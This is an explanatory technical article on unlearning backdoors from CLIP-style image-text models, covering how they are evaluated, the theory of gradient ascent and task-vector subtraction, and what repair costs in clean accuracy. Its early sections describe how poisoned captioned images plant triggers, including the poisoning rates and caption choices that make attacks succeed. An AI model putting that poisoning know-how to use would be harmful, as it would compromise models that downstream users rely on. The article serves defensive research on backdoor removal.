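# Removing backdoors from vision-language models by unlearning: which examples to forget and what it costs in clean accuracy

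## Backdoors in image-text models and how their removal is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered training data. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose. It behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the tampering. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first neural networks with backdoors in *BadNets*, including a classifier of handwritten digits. Models that learn from images and captions are especially vulnerable because their training data comes from the web and nobody reads all of it. One way to repair such a model is unlearning, a short extra round of training that makes it forget the tampered examples. It is difficult to do this without damaging the model's other abilities, and how difficult depends largely on which tampered examples the person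 repairing it can obtain.

### CLIP and its loss

Most of the experiments use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors, called embeddings, share one space, and training adjusts both encoders until the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction.

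For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $I_j$ be the embedding of the $j$-th image and $T_j$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

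The term $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is the dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding. Since both have length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$, which training adjusts along with the model's parameters, sets how much a difference in cosine counts. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine is higher by 0.1 gets about four times the weight.

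In the first sum, each fraction measures how well image $j$ matches its own caption relative to all $N$ captions in the batch. It approaches 1 only if the correct caption matches much better than the others. The second sum does the same for each caption across the $N$ images. The logarithm and the minus sign turn fractions near 1 into a loss near 0. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so a single training step pulls that many matching pairs together and pushes about a billion mismatched pairs apart.

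CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To use it as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and computes its embedding. CLIP then assigns a new image to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy by using the template instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy.

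### How a poisoned pair plants a backdoor

To make a model classify triggered images as "banana", an attacker adds the trigger to photographs of other things and replaces their captions with text such as "a photo of a banana". Training treats these poisoned pairs like any others and moves the embedding of each triggered image closer to that of its banana caption. Because the photographs have little in common except the trigger, the image encoder learns to map the trigger to "banana".

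This outcome is not guaranteed, because the loss would fall just as much if the text encoder moved the banana captions towards the pictures and the image encoder didn't change, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, therefore used many different captions that contain the target word, since moving one kind of image is simpler than moving many different sentences.

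Bansal and colleagues examined how a backdoor affects image embeddings by comparing 500 ImageNet photographs with triggered copies. In a CLIP model trained on clean data, the distances they report correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.8 between a photograph and its copy. In a poisoned model, the similarity was about 0.19, and the triggered copies formed a separate cluster regardless of what they depicted.

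An attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP model by poisoning very few of its training pairs. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million web images with captions, and poisoned 0.01% of it, or 300 pairs. About half of their attacks on the zero-shot classifier succeeded. Their much smaller figure of 0.0001%, or three pairs, is for a different attack, which has no trigger and makes the model misclassify a single chosen image. They estimate that an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set to match the poisoning rates of earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers.

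Bansal and colleagues got stronger results from the same data. With 75 poisoned pairs the success rate was 95%, and with 300 it was 98%. Part of the gap may come from the captions. Their attacker writes "a photo of a banana", which is close to the sentence the classifier uses at test time, whereas Carlini and Terzis did not give their attacker the test templates. The two teams also used different patches, batch sizes and training lengths, so the poisoning rate alone does not determine how strong a backdoor will be.

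A CLIP model trained from scratch on 3 million image-text pairs is a poor classifier, with about 19% accuracy on ImageNet. For a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's trained model on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 were poisoned. This setup, now the usual test, models an attacker who downloads a public model, tampers with it and uploads it again. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test the repair method UBT (Unlearning Backdoor Threats), again with "banana" as the target.

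The poisoning rate in this setting is 0.3%, thirty times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's headline figure, and the poisoned examples appear only in a few late passes over the data. Most results on removal are for backdoors planted late like this, and a backdoor learned throughout pretraining might be stored differently in the weights.

### The triggers that recur

Experiments on CLIP draw on a small stock of triggers, most of which researchers first devised for ordinary image classifiers.

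- BadNets is a small patch stuck onto the image. In the CLIP experiments of Bansal and colleagues it is a square of random noise, 16 pixels on a side, at a random position.
- Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a pattern into the whole picture. Bansal and colleagues use 80% original image and 20% noise.
- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), overlays a faint sinusoidal signal, which looks like soft stripes. The original attack left the labels alone, but the CLIP version also changes the captions.
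- SSBA hides a short text string in each picture as invisible noise. An encoder network computes the noise afresh for every image, so no two images carry the same pattern. It comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*.
- WaNet, from the paper *WaNet* (2021), bends the image slightly and smoothly, and people rarely notice.
- TrojVQA needs two keys, a patch in the image and a trigger word in the text, and the backdoor opens only when both are present. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, designed it for models that answer questions about pictures.

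Some studies add BadCLIP, a patch that its designers optimised against CLIP itself.

The choice of trigger affects the defender's options as well as the attacker's. Many defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, but Li and colleagues point out that this assumes all triggered images share one pattern, and SSBA's do not. Triggers also differ in how often they work before any repair. With the same 1,500 poisoned pairs, Liu and colleagues got Blended to work on 98% of test images and SSBA on only 66%, so the same success rate after a repair is a smaller drop for SSBA than for Blended.

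### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers evaluate a backdoored or repaired model with two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Bansal and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from ASR, because classifying a picture of a banana as "banana" is not evidence that the attack worked. For CLIP, researchers usually compute both numbers by zero-shot classification on ImageNet's validation images. A good repair brings ASR close to zero and leaves CA unchanged.

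A model can have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero and still misclassify triggered images. If it used to label a triggered image of a dog "banana" and now labels it "teapot", ASR counts the repair as a full success. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, use a stricter measure, the accuracy on triggered images against their true labels. Studies of CLIP mostly report ASR.

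Papers report the clean accuracy (CA) lost in removing a backdoor either as a drop in percentage points or as the share of the backdoored model's accuracy that is retained. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted a BadNets backdoor in CLIP, and the resulting model had a CA of 61.69% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.48%. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), estimates the change in weights that the trigger produces and subtracts it. It reduced ASR to 0.38% and CA to 59.28%. The loss in CA is 2.41 percentage points (61.69 − 59.28), which can also be reported as 96% of clean accuracy retained (59.28 / 61.69 = 0.961). Readers can easily mistake the 96% for the repaired model's accuracy.

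The two forms can rank repairs differently. CleanCLIP, the method in the paper of that name, repairs a model by further training on clean data. It reduced the CA of a model trained from scratch, which was already low, from 19.06% to 18.10%. This loss of 0.96 points is much smaller than TBAR's, but the model retained 95.0% of its original CA, slightly less than under TBAR.

Retention also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Abdelraheem and colleagues measure it against the backdoored model. CLIP scored 63.34% before any tampering, and planting the backdoor lowered that by 1.65 points. Compared with the original CLIP, the repaired model is down 4.06 points and retains 93.6% of the score. Using the backdoored model as the baseline is fair to the repair method, which did not cause the earlier loss, but a user who wants to know whether the repaired model is as good as the original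 needs the comparison with the original.

| | Loss in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired model against backdoored model (61.69%) | 2.41 | 96.1% |
| Repaired model against untouched CLIP (63.34%) | 4.06 | 93.6% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues repeated a set of experiments with four random seeds and found that the spread in CA after repair ranged from 0.3 to about 2 points, depending on dataset and trigger. When a table has only one run per method, a half-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one method preserves CA better than another.

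### Unlearning, and why not simply retrain

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. It grew out of privacy law, which in some places entitles people to have their data erased. The survey *Machine Unlearning* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gives the standard definition, which splits the training data $D$ into the part to remove, $D_u$, and the remainder, $D_r$. An unlearning algorithm takes the trained model and $D_u$ and should return a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D_r$ alone.

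The forget set consists of the examples the model should forget, and the retain set consists of examples used to preserve its other abilities while it forgets. In privacy cases, the two sets together make up the training data, but work on backdoor repair uses both terms more loosely. Abdelraheem and colleagues build their forget set by adding the trigger to 1,500 images, which the model need not have seen in training. Any examples that express the backdoor's rule can serve, because the goal is to remove that rule. The retain set may likewise be a small clean sample from outside the training data, and some methods use no retain set.

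The looser usage also affects the scores. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a recent survey, defines unlearning accuracy as 100% minus the model's accuracy on the forget set. For poisoned pairs, this definition makes sense only if "accuracy" means agreement with the attacker's caption. Unlearning accuracy is then close to 100% minus ASR, but measured on the forget set instead of on fresh test images.

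Privacy and backdoor repair also differ in how much accuracy a model should lose by forgetting. Deleting a person's genuine photographs removes useful information, so some loss is unavoidable. Poisoned pairs teach the model something false, so Goel and colleagues argue that removing their influence should not reduce accuracy and might even improve it. On that view, any clean accuracy that a backdoor repair loses is a side effect of the method.

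An alternative to unlearning is to delete the poisoned pairs and retrain from scratch. When the poison was in CLIP's pretraining data, this takes too much computation to be practical. Radford and colleagues' largest model with a transformer as image encoder took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, and their largest with a convolutional network took 18 days on 592. Someone who downloaded the model usually lacks the training data as well. Retraining takes far less computation in the usual test setting, where the poison is added in a brief fine-tuning run. A defender who has the 500,000 pairs from that run and OpenAI's original model could repeat the run without the poison. Liu and colleagues trained such a clean model as a reference for judging their repairs. A defender who lacks the pairs, or does not know which ones to drop, cannot retrain this way.

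Not knowing which pairs to drop is the more serious obstacle, because retraining works only if the deletion is complete. Suppose a defender finds 80% of the 1,500 poisoned pairs. The other 300 stay among the 500,000 and make up 0.06% of the data, six times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis planted working backdoors, so the new model can learn the trigger again. In privacy work, the retrained model is the standard that methods needing less compute try to match. Goel and colleagues rejected it as a standard for cases where only some of the poison has been found. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) take the same position.

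### What the defender knows

Results on backdoor removal vary widely, in large part because the defender has different information in different studies. Most of the experiments fall into four situations, depending on what the defender knows.

In the easiest setting, the defender knows either all the poisoned examples or the trigger itself, which is just as useful because it can be used to make any number of poisoned examples. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this the trigger-known setting, and it corresponds to a case where investigators have already caught and analysed the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) calls a defender with real backdoor samples "idealized" and includes one only as a reference point for other methods. Such experiments show how well a forgetting step works when it has the right target, but not how to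 find that target.

More often a defender would know only some of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues imagine a developer who carefully checks a random sample of the training data, finds some manipulated examples and lacks the resources to check the rest. They write $\alpha$ for the fraction of all manipulated examples that the developer has identified, and they judge an unlearning method by how small $\alpha$ can be while the method still works. They also assume that the identified examples are a random sample of all the manipulated ones. An attacker who used several triggers, some easier to spot than others, would break that assumption.

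The defender may instead have the entire training set but not know which pairs are poisoned. Liu and colleagues consider the operator of a training platform, who can inspect both the data and the trained model but cannot check half a million pairs by hand. The defender must therefore pick the forget set automatically, and a poor choice makes the model forget good examples and keep bad ones. This defender also lacks the trigger needed to measure ASR and can track only clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues have the defender give up some clean accuracy on the assumption that ASR will fall with it.

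Defence is hardest for someone who has downloaded a model and has some clean images, but can't access the training data and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this setting trigger-unknown. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* by default gives every defence it compares clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Without poisoned examples to forget, the defender can try trigger inversion, which uses the model's behaviour to reconstruct a substitute for the trigger, and then use that substitute to build a forget set. The alternative is clean fine-tuning, which needs no forget set and trains the model further on clean data to gradually remove the backdoor.

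## Theory: what a forgetting step does to the weights and to clean accuracy

Whichever examples a defender has, unlearning repairs the model by changing its weights. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L_f$ the model's average loss on the forget set, and $L_c$ its average loss on clean data. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a vector whose entries give how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training takes small steps against the gradient, scaled by the step size $\eta$.

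### Four update rules

Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so that the loss on the forget set rises:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

The captions in the forget set are the attacker's, so a higher loss means that the model agrees less with the attacker. The rule has no term for clean images. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, describe the usual remedy, which is to lower the loss on retained clean data in the same step:

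$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_c(\theta)$$

They work with text classifiers, but the formula is the same for images. In UBT, Liu and colleagues instead lower the cosine similarity between image and caption directly, averaged over the $n$ pairs to forget:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle I_i,T_i\rangle$$

UBT has no retain term either. It relies on choosing the pairs, and the words within their captions, narrowly enough that clean knowledge survives.

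TBAR takes a detour. Abdelraheem and colleagues start from the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and train further on triggered images with the attacker's captions, which makes the backdoor stronger. They record how every weight moved and then move the weights the other way:

$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t}-\theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta = \theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau$$

Here $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra training. The difference $\hat\tau$ is a task vector, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of it to subtract.

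Subtracting a task vector is identical to gradient ascent when the vector comes from a single gradient descent step. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves that one pass of plain gradient descent, with all the data in one batch, gives a task vector of exactly $-\eta\nabla L$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times that vector is an ascent step of size $\alpha\eta$.

With more than one step, gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction move the weights differently. Ignoring smaller terms, two ascent steps move them by $2\eta g+\eta^2Hg$, while subtracting a vector learned in two descent steps moves them by $2\eta g-\eta^2Hg$. Here $g$ is the starting gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The second ascent gradient is computed at a point with higher loss, where the slope is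 usually steeper than at the start, while the second gradient in the task vector is computed at a point with lower loss, where the slope is usually gentler.

Real fine-tuning takes many small-batch steps, often with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the exact result no longer holds. It may still be a fair guide to the direction of the weight change. In fine-tuning on vision datasets, Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients of the first five passes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first pass's gradient.

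*Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that a small $\alpha$ and a small learning rate have different effects. Both shrink the accumulated gradient by the same factor, but a smaller learning rate shrinks the curvature terms by the square of that factor. Unlike the learning rate, $\alpha$ can be changed after training, so one fine-tuning run gives a defender a line of candidate repairs to test.

### What a step costs on clean data

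Let $g_f$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the clean loss at the current weights. A Taylor expansion gives the clean loss after one ascent step:

$$L_c(\theta+\eta g_f)\approx L_c(\theta)+\eta\,\langle g_c,g_f\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_f^{\top}H_c\,g_f$$

The first-order cost is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is positive, the weight changes that weaken the backdoor also hurt clean predictions. If it is zero, the step is free to first order, and if it is negative, clean loss falls. The forget loss meanwhile rises by about $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$, so each unit of forgetting costs

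$$\frac{\langle g_c,g_f\rangle}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert}\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. Clean accuracy (CA) drops only when the extra loss changes which class comes first, so the formula does not translate directly into percentage points.

In a well-trained model $g_c$ is close to zero, because training stops where the clean loss is nearly flat. The first ascent step therefore barely raises the clean loss, whatever the angle between $g_c$ and $g_f$, and the increase comes from the curvature term. After that step the clean gradient has grown to about $g_c+\eta H_cg_f$, so the next step raises the clean loss more. If the forget gradient stayed constant, the curvature part of the total increase would grow with the square of the number of steps.

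With the clean loss included as a retain term, the same calculation gives a first-order change in clean loss of $\eta(\langle g_c,g_f\rangle-\lVert g_c\rVert^2)$. The correction, $-\eta\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, is weak while $g_c$ is small and strengthens as damage accumulates, so the retain term increasingly resists damage but does not prevent it entirely.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured the angle between the average gradients of clean and triggered images, using a batch of 1,024. They did this for 14 attacks on a ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. The angle was 78.8° for BadNets, 72.6° for Blended and 65.4° for WaNet, but only 43.0° for a composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features. They count about 70° as orthogonal, which is generous because two gradients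 at that angle still have a cosine of 0.34.

They also report that repair works better on backdoors with larger angles. SEAM, one of the unlearning-based defences they tested, cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 1.45% but left that of the composite attack at 52.35%. However, the angle does not fully predict how well repair works. SIG has an angle of 72.2°, about the same as Blended, but NAD, another unlearning-based defence, left SIG's ASR at 96.47% and cut Blended's to 2.22%. An attacker can also deliberately reduce the angle. When Zhang and colleagues made a patch trigger work only on images of one class, the angle fell to between 47° and 50°.

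The same inner product determines how clean fine-tuning affects the backdoor. A descent step on clean data changes the forget loss by $-\eta\langle g_c,g_f\rangle$ to first order, so if the gradients are orthogonal, the step leaves the backdoor alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a linearised network, a backdoor learned early survives later training on the clean task if that training moves the weights at right angles to the backdoor's gradients. To first order, then, a backdoor that can be unlearned with little loss of clean accuracy is also hard to remove by fine-tuning on clean data.

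### Projecting out the shared component

If the cost comes from the overlap between two gradients, a defender can remove the overlap before taking the step. UPGP, a method from Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *UPGP*, projects the unlearning gradient onto the null space of the clean gradient, meaning the set of directions at right angles to it. For a single averaged clean gradient the projection is

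$$g_\perp=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

By construction $\langle g_c,g_\perp\rangle=0$, so the first-order cost vanishes. The price is slower forgetting. A projected step raises the forget loss by $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2\sin^2\varphi$ instead of $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$. Applied to the angles that Zhang and colleagues measured, this gives:

| Trigger | Angle | Cosine (first-order overlap) | Forgetting speed kept after projection |
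|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.19 | 96% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 0.30 | 91% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.42 | 83% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.73 | 46% |

For the usual triggers, projection gives up little. For the composite attack it discards more than half of the useful step.

UPGP uses the same inner product to find poisoned samples, which are affected less than clean ones when the model forgets a batch of clean data. Across six attack scenarios and two network architectures, it reduced ASR by 96.34 percentage points on average and raised robust accuracy by 83.68 points, while maintaining main-task performance. If robust accuracy here means what it normally does, accuracy on triggered images against their true labels, then most of the images no longer assigned to the attacker's class were classified correctly.

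Projection guarantees less than the results show. It leaves the curvature term in place, so large steps can still raise the clean loss. It also protects only the clean examples whose gradients enter the calculation, and only as those gradients are combined. If $g_c$ is a batch average, the loss can rise on some clean images and fall on others while the average stays the same, so accuracy on a rare class could drop unnoticed.

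### Why ascent has no natural stopping point

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_je^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss on a poisoned example is $-\log p_*$, where $p_*$ is the probability of the attacker's class. Gradient descent can't lower this loss below zero, but gradient ascent can raise it without limit. The loss is 0.1 when $p_*=0.90$, 4.6 when $p_*=0.01$ and 9.2 when $p_*=0.0001$, although the backdoor fails equally in the last two cases.

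Ascent also pushes harder as the backdoor weakens. The derivative of the loss with respect to the attacker's logit is $p_*-1$, so the push against that logit has strength $1-p_*$. This strength rises nearly tenfold, from 0.10 at $p_*=0.90$ to 0.99 at $p_*=0.01$. By then the backdoor has gone, and the extra force produces changes that serve no purpose. Abdelraheem and colleagues saw this in CLIP, where one or two passes of ascent worked well but further passes often caused sharp drops in CA.

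A task vector avoids the runaway because the defender obtains it by gradient descent. The training loss has a floor, so the gradients shrink as the model approaches it, and the resulting vector has a limited length and a fixed direction. The defender must still choose $\alpha$, and subtracting too much also damages the model.

UBT's objective also has a minimum, since a cosine can't go below −1, but it reaches that minimum only when the image and caption embeddings point in opposite directions. This is too far, because the image and caption are already unrelated when the angle $\beta$ between their embeddings is 90°. The slope of the cosine with respect to $\beta$ has size $\sin\beta$, which is largest at 90°, so training would keep pushing the embeddings apart past that point. A bounded loss prevents the most extreme forgetting, but the defender still has to decide when to stop.

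### How ascent can send the trigger to another class

Raising the loss on "banana" tells the model which answer is wrong without telling it which is right. Chapagain and colleagues derive the consequence from the softmax gradient:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_*)}{\partial z_*}=p_*-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_*)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad\text{for every other class }k$$

Ascent lowers the logit of the attacker's label and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. For example, a backdoored model might give a triggered photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "banana", 0.08 for "lemon" and 0.02 for "dog". If an ascent step changes each logit by ten times its gradient, the first step lowers the banana logit by 1.0 and raises the lemon logit by 0.8 and the dog logit by 0.2.

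| Class | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (attacker's target) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.991 |
| Dog (true class) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

Lemon starts four times as likely as dog and ends 130 times as likely. This happens even in the limit of very small steps, where lemon has about 98% of the probability by the time banana has fallen to 1%. The model now calls the dog a lemon, an error that ASR does not count. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting.

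Whether this happens depends on the runner-up class. If "dog" had held the 0.08, the same arithmetic would have restored the correct label. For the trigger to acquire a new target, many different triggered images must share a runner-up. That is plausible in CLIP, where Bansal and colleagues found that triggered images formed one cluster regardless of what they depicted. The example also assumes that each logit can change independently, whereas a real step changes weights that all classes and images share. A retain term does not directly protect against a new target, because the retain set contains no triggered images with true labels.

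Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, avoids the problem by specifying the right answer. It trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions, which measures how much they differ. If that divergence is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger can change each class's probability by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, so $\epsilon=0.02$ limits the change to 0.1. This bound holds only for inputs and triggers where the divergence is that small.

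The derivation is for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so applying it to CLIP is an inference. CLIP's contrastive loss has the same softmax form, with the captions in the batch in place of the classes. Ascent on this loss pushes a triggered image's embedding in the direction of $\sum_kp_kT_k-T_{\text{own}}$, away from its own caption and towards the other captions it already resembles. If the batch contains only poisoned pairs, all those captions name bananas, and whatever they have in common cancels out of the difference. In theory, ascent on such a batch does little to weaken the link between trigger and banana directly. Ascent has removed backdoors from CLIP in experiments, so the cancellation can't be the only effect there, but it is still a reason to check what else is in the batch.

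UBT's similarity objective has no competing captions, so the runner-up no longer gains the most. The step moves the image embedding directly away from the banana caption's embedding, and every class loses similarity in proportion to how close its caption is to banana's. Suppose a triggered dog image has cosines of 0.30 with "banana", 0.27 with "lemon" and 0.25 with "dog", and that the banana caption has a cosine of 0.9 with lemon's and 0.7 with dog's. Subtracting 0.2 times the banana embedding leaves 0.10, 0.09 and 0.11, so "dog" wins. (Rescaling the image embedding to length 1 does not change the order.) But if there is also a class "anchor", which starts at 0.22 and whose caption has a cosine of only 0.5 with banana's, it ends at 0.12 and beats "dog". The similarity objective therefore changes which classes triggered images are likely to be assigned to, but does not ensure that they are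 assigned to the true class.

If the text encoder is being trained, the loss can also fall because the encoder shifts the embeddings of the banana captions away from those of the triggered images. The model may then misclassify ordinary bananas.

### Weight disentanglement

The inner product describes one small step. A stronger property, weight disentanglement, covers edits of any size. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined it to explain why adding and subtracting task vectors works at all. For a clean task with vector $\tau_c$ and a trigger task with vector $\tau_t$, both starting from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, it requires

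$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c)&\text{if }x\text{ is a clean image}\\ f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)&\text{if }x\text{ is a triggered image}\end{cases}$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's output for image $x$. In words, the trigger vector has no effect on clean images and the clean vector has none on triggered ones. If the property held exactly, a defender could subtract the whole trigger vector and lose no clean accuracy.

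Real models satisfy it only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the departure from it:

$$\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t)=\sum_{i\in\{c,t\}}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_i}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i),\;f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the distribution of images for task $i$, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. The error is the sum of two disagreement rates, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

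For pairs of ordinary tasks in CLIP, error was low close to the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. The property comes from pretraining. Randomly initialised networks fine-tuned separately on eight tasks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about chance level.

Forgetting an ordinary task in this way is incomplete and also lowers accuracy on other data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted task vectors from a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), limiting the coefficient so that the model kept 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on the task to forget fell from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. With a larger model (ViT-L/14), accuracy on the task to forget fell further, from 64.4% to 18.0%, with a similar loss on ImageNet.

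Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that if the output is approximated as linear in the weights, disentanglement means that one task's vector is orthogonal to the gradient of the output on every input of the other task. This is stricter than requiring a zero inner product between average loss gradients, because gains on some images can't offset losses on others. The condition is met if the two tasks use separate internal features, but they say this rarely happens in practice.

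A noise patch shares few features with photographs, so the theory predicts that removing one should reduce clean accuracy less than forgetting a set of natural images. Removing a trigger made of ordinary objects should reduce it substantially. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) supports the first prediction by proving, for a class of nonlinear transformers, that subtracting one task's vector can unlearn that task and keep another if the tasks are unrelated and the coefficient is not too large. The proof assumes that each task's vector is trained separately, but a defender has to estimate the trigger's vector from a model that learned the trigger and the clean task together.

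Abdelraheem and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly on backdoored CLIP models. They chose the coefficient $\alpha^*$ that brought ASR to zero, took $\alpha^*\hat\tau$ as the trigger vector and defined the clean vector as the rest of the weight change since pretraining. They found low error over a large region of coefficients.

Part of that result follows from the set-up. With both coefficients at 1, the combined model is the backdoored model, and adding only the clean vector gives the repaired model. The clean half of the error is then the share of clean images on which these two models disagree, which is close to what comparing CA before and after repair already measures. The triggered half is new evidence, because it is low only if the trigger vector carries the backdoor on its own, so that adding it to the untouched CLIP makes that model treat triggered images as the backdoored model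 does.

### Does a small forget set suffice?

None of these rules says how many examples the forget set needs. Liu and colleagues argue from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how far a model's performance on its training sample can differ from its performance on new data, that UBT can manage with few. They start from a standard inequality. Let $G$ be the loss on new data minus the loss on a sample of $n$ examples, both averaged over the models that training might produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

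$$G\le\sqrt{\frac{KL(Q_D\Vert Q_0)+\log\frac{n+2}{\delta}}{2n-1}}$$

$Q_0$ is a probability distribution over models before training, and $Q_D$ is the distribution after training on the sample $D$. The less training changes the distribution, the smaller the KL term and the fewer examples it takes to keep the gap $G$ below a chosen value $r$.

To solve for $n$, they replace the logarithmic term with a power of $2n-1$, which is valid for large $n$, and get a condition of the form $(KL+C_0)/(2n-1)^{\epsilon}\le r^2$, where $C_0$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. The rearrangement contains a slip. The condition gives

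$$n\ge\frac12\left(\frac{KL+C_0}{r^2}\right)^{1/\epsilon}+\frac12$$

but they put the 2 inside the bracket, where it is raised to the power $1/\epsilon$ as well. For $\epsilon=0.5$ this makes the required number about half of what it should be. The slip does not affect the qualitative point that a smaller divergence means fewer examples.

The argument depends more on the next step. A model retrained without the poison should be much closer to the backdoored model than to the original pretrained model, because its training data differ from the backdoored model's by only 0.3%. Liu and colleagues put its divergence from the backdoored model at about a quarter of its divergence from the pretrained model, and conclude that unlearning needs little data. They acknowledge that they do not show the larger divergence explicitly, and they do not explain how to turn individual trained models into the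 distributions over models that the inequality requires.

Even if we grant the ratio, the inequality would favour fine-tuning on a few clean pairs just as much as forgetting a few poisoned ones, because it implies that a small change to the weights needs few examples from whichever distribution the loss is defined on. Applied to a forget set, it would at best guarantee that low similarity on those pairs extends to new triggered pairs, and it would guarantee nothing about clean images.

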